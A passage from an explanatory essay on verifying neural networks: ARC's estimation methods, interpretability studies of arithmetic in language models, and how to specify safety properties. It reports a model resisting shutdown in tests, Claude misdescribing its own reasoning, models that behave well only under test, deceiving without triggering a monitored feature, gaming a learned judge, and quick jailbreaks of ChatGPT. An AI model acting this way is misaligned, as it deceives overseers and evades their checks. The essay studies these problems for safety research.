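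Means, variances and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Higher orders describe relations among three or more neurons that the first two don't capture. Wu and colleagues start with the cumulants of the input, which is Gaussian (bell-shaped) random noise, and estimate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order. Including higher orders takes more computation but gives better estimates if the layers are wide enough.

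They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. This holds when n is large and the required accuracy is high. The proof is for polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight, the highest-order version did worse than sampling. They measured computation in arithmetic operations. Their code often takes longer to run than sampling because they haven't optimised it.

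The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, the network's last step outputs 1 if a value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30 percent. That many samples would usually include no examples of such a rare event.

If such estimates worked during training, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the training data. As a first step, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates of the error instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is only guaranteed to be accurate for random networks, and the small network stops being random as it learns.

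The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first half of a proof by induction. The base case is the random weights that every network starts with. The second half would be a method for updating the estimate after each training step. Training can make particular high-order relations important, and a method that drops high orders would miss them. ARC thinks an explanation could list the relations to track, and it expects the second half to be much harder. As of 2025, it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the last set of weights.

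Even the base case is incomplete. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows", and it set up a public contest to improve them. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a round with 32 layers, starting in June 2026, and raised the total prize money to more than $150,000.

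Contestants may use any method, but ARC strongly expects the best ones to be mechanistic. Two contestants' own reports suggest that running the network is still useful when the network is deep. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used the same fixed set of input points for every network and reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. This method avoids random sampling but still learns from the network's outputs, which shows why ARC's rough guide can't serve as a definition. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) averages an estimate from the network's weights with one from sampling, counting the first three times as much, and reports that the average beats either estimate alone.

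### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, which describes a set of very small neural networks that ARC had been trying to explain. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

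| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong for about 1 list in 13,000 | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The 10-parameter network has to tell which of two numbers is smaller. Its ReLU neurons divide the possible pairs of numbers into six regions, and within each region the network multiplies the two numbers by fixed coefficients and compares the results. In four regions the coefficients differ in a direction that always gives the right answer. In the other two they should be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,000. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same. ARC used this to calculate the error rate with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of pairs.

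The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Of these, 14 bits come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the first four regions, and 22 from the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of selection, so it claims a full understanding.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so going through them one by one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

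For the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron stores approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. A person building a network for the list task by hand could use the same step, m := m + ReLU(x − m), so the trained network partly relies on the same invariant as the written loop. The network also starts from 0, like the faulty version of the loop, so the sum is 0 if every number is negative.

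Three more neurons store similar quantities, such as the largest number when one recent item is left out. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have strong connections to many others, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built one. It also had no way to deal with the approximation errors. ARC therefore couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and it offered this as an open challenge. ARC thinks an estimate that matched sampling would be a major breakthrough.

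Several readers took up the challenge. One found that the activity of four neurons closely fits a formula based on the largest number, the second largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right if every number except the top two is set to zero, and described how the network keeps track of positions. An ARC researcher asked this reader to turn the description into an estimate and to deduce the relations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader worked out how the network behaves given which neurons are active at each step, but the discussion ended without an estimate.

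In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, another reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy exactly from the weights and got 0.953019, matching the sampling result to six decimal places. The code is private, so nobody else has confirmed this. An average over a million random lists would typically be off by about 0.0002, so such a close match suggests that the calculation may have used the same lists as the sampling.

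### A former researcher's objections

A researcher who worked on ARC's theory from late 2023 to January 2025 left because he had become sceptical of the plan, and then published a detailed critique. He puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and reports that ARC's staff usually put it at 10 to 20 percent.

One objection is that some surprising mathematical facts may lack an explanation of roughly their own length. ARC's researchers looked for such facts and found a worrying candidate in the Hadamard conjecture. According to this conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it, even a heuristic one. Nobody has a general formal language for heuristic arguments, and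 he thinks creating one would revolutionize mathematics.

His greatest worry is about facts that a network has learned from data. Explanations have to take some of these as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". But if they may accept anything that held in training, they could accept "the model behaves well when asked to", and would then be useless for detecting deception. He saw no good way to decide which facts to accept. A search that tried to explain too much could be just as bad. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, the search might use all its compute rediscovering gravity, which the model hasn't learned, and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

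He raised a similar problem about goals. People explain food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want it there. They could likewise explain an AI system that guards a diamond by saying that it is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond. But this explanation would be equally true of a system that had tampered with the camera.

One ARC researcher replied that a framework for explaining networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. After further thought, he conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid the problem of learned facts.

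Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC no longer intends to treat any fact about a computation as given. For example, a chess network's losses after giving up its queen should follow from the rules of chess and the network's weights. ARC may assume only facts about the outside world, and its search should prefer simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the search should look for simpler facts that imply it. Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation, because a single explanation of the whole model should help answer any typical question about it. He agreed with part of the criticism about goals, accepting that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the second will be safe.

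This answer removes some of the vagueness the critic complained about, but it makes the task larger, because ARC now has to explain everything a network computes. It hasn't managed this for a network with 432 parameters. The critic had said that a method able to explain several small networks on different tasks would surprise him and give him some hope, but ARC hasn't produced one yet.

### What an estimate can't guarantee

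Unlike a sound verifier, a heuristic explanation can lead to a false conclusion about a network if the explanation leaves out a relation. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions, such as seL4's assumption that the hardware works, but their authors can list those assumptions, which nobody can do for the relations missing from a heuristic explanation.

An estimate also usually describes an average. ARC's principle requires accuracy only for typical questions, and a low average risk doesn't rule out a disaster on one input that an attacker might find. ARC's plan includes training a second system to search for kinds of input on which catastrophes are more likely, so that developers can train the model on those inputs. This could reduce the risk, but it wouldn't cover every input.

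A small program can check an Isabelle proof, whoever wrote it, but ARC's estimators may have to accept explanations they can't check. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping one whose average output happens to be unusually high. A program that follows the search can record that this network is unusual, but it may have no short way to demonstrate it. ARC considers this acceptable because the program that writes the explanation would come with a guarantee of accuracy on average. Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would multiply its running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. Developers can safely let a language model propose invariants because a verifier rejects the wrong ones, but they couldn't safely let an untrusted model propose explanations that the estimator can't check.

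An estimate would still be enough for some purposes. The list transformers make mistakes, so the only question about their overall performance is how often, and a good estimate is more useful here than a loose lower bound. An estimate would also help developers make a rare failure rarer. It is a poor substitute for proof when a single failure would be unacceptable and someone may be trying to cause it.

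### ARC under Christiano

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, while Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI systems are broadly superhuman. He sees ARC's work as a backup for that case. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks a few years of its work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

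ARC is also looking for someone to automate as much of its research as possible with language models. The contest is partly an experiment in such automation, since contestants may use language models freely and a program can score the results.

Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The AlgZoo networks are an obvious test, and he says explaining them would be a huge milestone.

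## How much of a language model's reasoning has been explained?

ARC hasn't fully explained a network with 432 parameters, and language models have billions. Researchers who study language models therefore try to explain one narrow behaviour at a time. Addition is a good test case because it has an exact specification and people know a short program for it.

An addition program written by a person applies the same carrying rule at every digit, so one invariant is enough to prove it correct for numbers of any length. The language models in most of the studies can't work this way because they don't receive separate digits. Llama 3, for example, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Given "36 + 59 =", it has to produce the token 95 from the tokens 36 and 59 in one pass.

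### Three accounts of addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, uses to add 36 and 59. The approximate path takes a number near 36 and a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

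When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of addition, including carrying the 1. But it had computed the sum with the same features as before, so the description was wrong. A model's own account of its reasoning therefore can't serve as the explanation that a proof relies on.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle

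360° × a / T

and the main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. On the circle with period 10, leaving out full turns, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where all numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95.

The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could distinguish positions on it precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. The circles with shorter periods help to separate 95 from 94 and 96. For example, the circle with period 2 puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides.

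In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers' positions to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the positions for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they couldn't find this calculation in the model. They can describe what goes into the central step and what comes out, but not how the step works.

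In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and found that most of the neurons important for arithmetic follow narrow rules of thumb. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, and the increases add up until the right answer has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

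These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also depends on the sum's position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as one part of a larger mixture, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding angles may be one of several methods a model uses. Models may also divide the work differently. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention layers work out remainders. In GPT-J, by contrast, MLPs do most of the calculation. An explanation of one model may therefore not apply to another.

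### How much of the behaviour they cover

The table gives the main tests of the last two accounts.

| Account | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules | Llama 3 8B | keep the circuit and set everything else to average values | faithfulness of 96% |
| Narrow rules | Llama 3 8B | compare the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a list of rules | 91% fit a rule |
| Circles | GPT-J | keep 1% of neurons and set the others to average values | 80% of sums still right |
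| Circles | GPT-J | also replace those neurons' inputs with values from the fitted formula | about 75% of the performance with the real inputs |

To get the figure of 96 percent, Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer, then rescale the result so that the full model gets 100 percent. This is different from accuracy, so if the circuit scored 96 percent on every sum, it would never be right, because some wrong answer would always score slightly higher.

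Both groups ran these tests only on sums that the model gets right. On the 10,000 sums, Llama 3.1 8B is 98.0 percent accurate, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. A proof of a lower bound on accuracy would have to separate the sums a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and the accounts contain little that would help with this. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums of each kind and found that, on average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong, although they had expected fewer. The only other difference they found was that the rules raised the right answer's score slightly less when the model was wrong.

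A computer can measure a model's accuracy on 10,000 sums by trying them all, without any explanation of how the model adds. But a language model also has to add in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, Claude has to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Addition might help in a practically unlimited number of texts, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that it should add.

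### The same neurons in different tasks

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could find the answer by moving around that circle. When the researchers copied the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February.

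They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. The neurons form groups, each responsible for a circle with a different period. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. Removing the two neurons that distinguish odd from even made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer.

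This is probably the most detailed account of a calculation in a general-purpose language model so far, but it covers only the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, the step where many of its mistakes seem to happen. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, they still found the correct sum inside it 63 percent of the time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model is always right when the sum is 12 or less and doesn't wrap around to a new year. Over sums up to 96, its accuracy is only 36.3 percent.

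Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles. Goodfire, a research company, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its plain-language summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Feucht and colleagues also don't assume that other models work the same way.

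Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. They found a small shared set. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures. The neurons are near the end of the calculation, so the copied activations may already contain the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the different forms use the same neurons, but it doesn't explain why those neurons had the wrong activations in the failed runs.

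### How to make an attribution graph

The studies of arithmetic started with a task that people already understood. Anthropic's method, the attribution graph, is meant to work on any prompt, including ones where researchers have no idea what to expect. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to Lindsey and colleagues' study, introduces the method on a smaller model with 18 layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the steps were:

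1. Train a replacement network to imitate the model's MLPs. It had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, add the difference as an "error node". Copy the original's attention patterns and keep them fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature and error node contributes to later features and to the output. The features and error nodes are the points of the graph, and the contributions are the lines between them.
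4. Remove the points and lines that hardly affect the output.
5. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, give the features labels, and group the ones that play a similar role.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or exchange some of these groups, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to "Sacramento". The model therefore identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

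Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They write that even in the published cases, which come from that quarter, the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement network may have lacked the features.

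The method also has gaps by design. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, when Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French, an important part of the calculation seems to work by changing what the model attends to, and the graph leaves that part out.

### One answer and every input

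Even a completely correct graph for "36 + 59 =" could leave open how the model handles 36 + 58. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours. At that speed, one person would need five to ten years to go through all 10,000 two-digit sums. A language model could now do much of that reading, but the result would be 10,000 separate explanations, while an ordinary adder program needs only one invariant.

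The two paths in Claude suggest what a general argument would look like. If the approximate path is always less than 5 away from the true sum, then the nearest number with the right last digit is always the right answer. Someone would therefore have to prove three things:

- The exact path gives the right last digit for all 100 pairs of digits.
- The approximate path is never wrong by 5 or more.
- Nothing else in the network ever overrules the two paths.

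The first would take 100 checks if the path depended only on the last digits. The third is much harder because it is about everything the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, sometimes competing. A proof would have to assume the worst about every mechanism that nobody has explained. So far, certified limits on how far a replacement network can differ from a language model exist only for single layers, and they are mostly too loose to help.

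The same gap matters for safety because safety requirements usually state that something never happens, which a few examples can't establish. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, and one good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. They warn that an audit that found nothing wrong using their present methods would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because it could easily have missed a problem.

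*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding partly as being able to predict a network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, "even on arbitrary inputs". None of the accounts of addition comes close to meeting this standard. They helped predict the effects of particular interventions, which is a much easier test.

### Facts that nobody can shorten

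Addition follows a rule, so a short explanation of it could exist, but much of what a language model has learned follows no rule. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described the early layers of a language model as something like a database. Given the words "Eiffel Tower", these layers retrieve a record that includes Paris, and later layers use the record to answer whatever question the text contains.

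Suppose a model has memorised the birthplaces of a million people, each in one of 1,000 cities. If the birthplaces follow no pattern, each takes about 10 bits to specify, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A full explanation of the model's answers about them then needs about 10 million bits, as many as the list itself. Real birthplaces have some pattern, since a person's name often suggests a country, so the true figure would be lower, but the explanation would still be far too long to fit on a page.

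Programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and handle it well. A program that looks up birthplaces also needs the full list, but the code that searches it is short. Because the code and the list are separate, a programmer can prove that the code returns whatever the list contains, and someone else can check the entries.

A network's facts are mixed in with the rest of the model. Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had changed the fact itself. But later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a signal so strong that it overrode unrelated facts. Moving a model's facts into an ordinary database, as Tegmark hopes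 to do, would require separating them from the rest of the model much more cleanly than this edit did.

### Training a model to be readable

Developers could also train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them all.

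For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects quotation marks, records whether they are single or double, and uses attention to copy the type to the end of the text. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

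Another circuit works out how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long text would dilute this average, and used this to construct inputs that fool the model. Their explanation correctly predicted failures on untried inputs, which the accounts of addition in Llama could not do. The circuit also shows that a mechanism can be readable and still be wrong. A programmer would count the brackets instead, and a proof about the averaging circuit would need to limit the length of the text.

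Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. Even 100 times as much would be too much for developers of the largest models. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between ability and readability, but they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method might still be useful for building a small readable model that imitates one behaviour of a large one, and Gao and colleagues report early results of this kind. Verification would then again require proving that the two models match.

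Developers may sometimes be able to make a model somewhat more readable without giving up performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* compares two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B further on the questions about months. One rewards right answers, while the other directly trains the model's internal circles towards their ideal shape. Both made the circles more regular. Ordinary training on a task may therefore sometimes move a model closer to a simple explanation, but the evidence here comes from only one task in one model.

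### Is full understanding still a sensible goal?

Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer language models. By the time Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding them deeply and reliably before companies build systems at or above human level. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues set out their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now start from problems that matter for safety, use whatever method works, and measure progress on tasks whose results they can check.

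One of his reasons is that simple methods often do well. In some tests, a model had interfered with an attempt to shut it down, and Nanda's team wanted to find out whether it was trying to preserve itself. They read the reasoning it had written before acting. It seemed to be acting on the assumption that it should finish its maths problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals. Meanwhile, sparse autoencoders, which the field had put a lot of effort into, had turned out less useful than many people expected.

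His other main reason is that no safety method can provide the certainty people want from interpretability. As Wiblin put it, even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, deception could be in the other 10 percent. Nanda still thinks a method that detects deception fairly reliably would be very valuable as one of several imperfect safeguards.

Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and that it helps most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with a model that behaves well and one that only pretends to. He compares it to using a debugger to inspect a program as it runs, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. He also cites circuits that have become smaller and more faithful as evidence of progress. Lindsey and colleagues expect better methods to replace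 their own, but think their successes with it make it clearer how much understanding an audit would need.

Nanda's case is strong for the next few years. The best explanations available in 2026 cover steps such as adding two small numbers, in models far less capable than the leading ones. But his argument is about time and priorities, and doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. The two sides also need different things from an explanation, since understanding part of a model can help catch it deceiving, but proving that it never deceives requires accounting for every part that could affect the result.

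## What property of a language model would one prove?

Even if people could account for every part of a language model, they couldn't prove that it never deceives anyone until someone had defined deception precisely enough for a machine to check. The specification for the list task is that the output is a member of the list and no member is larger. A short program can check this using only the list and the output. People want something closer to "it does not help anyone cause harm" from a chatbot, and the text of a conversation isn't enough to check that.

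### What the text leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a particular safe without the combination, and the chatbot explains. The answer is harmless if the person owns the safe and has forgotten the combination, but harmful if the person is a burglar. A specification over text is a rule Q(x, y) that accepts or rejects y as an answer to the question x. Because x and y are the same in both cases, the rule must accept both or reject both, so it gets one of them wrong however carefully it is written.

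A stricter rule could reject every answer that might do harm in some situation. It would exclude many useful answers about medicine, chemistry and computer security, and it could still miss harm that someone puts together from several innocent-looking answers. The alternative is to include in the specification a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a "world model". The paper points out that without one, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens as a result.

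The same difficulty arises with ordinary programs. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the program controls both motors. Proving that a program never crashes a stranger's database is much harder, because a series of normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in the database. The proof would need a description of the database, including its bugs.

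Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This avoids having to model the world, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs off the network. People would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Even a ban on one exact piece of text has to be stated carefully. A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that softmax computes from the model's scores. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking the model can produce any text. A proof that it "never" produces a particular text must either show that the text's probability is very small or apply to a version of the model that discards unlikely tokens.

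### Robustness and averages

Local robustness is one property people can state exactly, but it only guarantees consistency. A model that gives the same dangerous instructions however someone words the request is still robust. A small change in wording should also sometimes change the answer, as when "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" becomes "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?"

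One could also prove a limit on how often the model fails, as Gross and colleagues did for the list transformers. They counted every list as equally likely. For a chatbot, someone has to decide how much each conversation counts, and that choice may soon be out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles, although a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of the same clean record. The estimate no longer applies if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

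A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, who look for the questions on which a model fails. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The problem would be worse if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, because its measured failure rate would then be no guide to how it behaves in use.

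### A learned judge

Since nobody can write a formula for harm, developers could train a second network to recognise it. If f is the language model and J is the judge, the specification becomes:

for every question x in some set, J(x, f(x)) = "acceptable"

This is as exact as any other verification query, because J is a fixed network with known weights. In principle, a verifier could join J to the language model and search for a question whose answer J rejects. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). Level 2 includes plain-language rules that a black-box AI system interprets, and level 4 includes logical formulas in which learned networks stand for some of the concepts.

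A proof about f is then only as reliable as the judge, J. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one harmful answer in 1,000. That might be tolerable if the model produced harmful answers rarely and only by accident. But if a system tries 1,000 different harmful answers, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. Training that rewards a model for passing the judge can have a similar effect, because it favours any answer that passes, including harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful when people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be extremely accurate if the system is good at planning.

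To verify the judge, people would need a specification of harm, which the judge was supposed to replace. They can train the judge on people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, however much data there is. For instance, if someone always picks tea over coffee, we still don't know how much they would pay to avoid coffee. People can also test the judge, which may be easier than testing the model if the judge is smaller and stays the same while models change, but the guarantee about the model would still depend on those tests.

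### Statements about features

Interpretability offers another way to write specifications. Some researchers would like to prove statements such as "on these inputs, this circuit cannot activate the feature for deception". They can define "active" exactly, for example as a weighted sum of activations above some threshold, which is a condition a verifier can handle.

One advocate of such proofs wants to prove narrow properties of leading models, and doesn't expect anyone to prove that they never produce harmful output. He compares this to work on Chrome, where people can prove that particular routines use memory safely but can't prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, a comparable result might be that a circuit can't bypass a safeguard unless a certain feature is active. Another suggestion is to prove that whenever feature A is active, feature B is active too. People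 would have to know what A and B stand for, but not how the network gets from one to the other.

The objection is that a feature's meaning is an empirical claim, which researchers infer from examples and experiments. By contrast, someone could build a network for the list task by hand from steps of the form m := m + ReLU(x − m), in which m equals the largest number in the input so far. People can prove this equation as an invariant, so a proof about m is also a proof about the list. Nobody has an equation like this for deception. If someone did, they could put it directly in the specification and wouldn't need the feature.

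A proof that the deception feature stays inactive would therefore establish a fact about the network's arithmetic. Concluding that the model doesn't deceive would still depend on the observed link between the feature and deception, which could be wrong. The feature might respond to stories about liars more than to lying, or the model might deceive through some other part that the researchers haven't found. If developers kept training the model until the proof succeeded, the model might also learn to deceive without activating the feature.

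Still, this would split the problem into a part that people prove and a part they test. That could be an improvement if testing what a feature means is easier than testing a model in every kind of conversation. The proof would also have to cover many layers at once, which today's certified limits for replacement networks don't do.

### Limits on the surrounding system

A specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for the network inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can define safe driving for a car even if they can't define what it means to classify every object correctly. For a language model that acts through software, a specification might be that the program around the model never sends data to an address outside an approved list, whatever text the model produces. Because this covers every possible output, it can be proved by ordinary software verification,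 without using the model's weights or understanding the model.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this to physical machines. Drones, DNA synthesisers, computer chips and other sensitive equipment would contain secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before carrying it out. An AI system could remain a black box as long as it supplied a proof that its proposed action follows the rules. People wouldn't need to trust the system or read its proofs, because a program of about 300 lines can check them. They would start with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and they accept that "don't drive humanity extinct" is harder to specify.

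They also argue that this is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful adversary may find it. But the only proof might be to try every input, which would take far too much computation for a language model, so a system could be safe without anyone ever being able to prove it. The argument also applies only to properties that someone has managed to specify.

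Limits on the surrounding system work best when harm can happen only through something that people control, like a network connection or a DNA synthesiser. They help much less when the model's only output is advice to a person. The software can record or block advice, but it needs a specification of harmful advice to decide what to block.

### Modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the AI system, however it works inside, meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes. The result can be a proof or a reliable limit on the probability of failure.

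They also mention extracting a readable policy from the network and proving things about that instead. Either approach could be easier, but they suspect that using the world model often will be, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. That comparison is fair for chess, but a chatbot's surroundings include the people who read its answers, and no one has a short list of rules that describe how those people behave.

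Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model include a set of possible human behaviours and that the proof hold for all of them. This is sound, but a large enough set would include burglary, and the proof would then fail for any answer that could help a burglar. Using a smaller set would require evidence that real people's behaviour stays within it.

The guarantee also weakens if the world model might be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system should stay safe with a probability of at least

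(1 − ε)ⁿ

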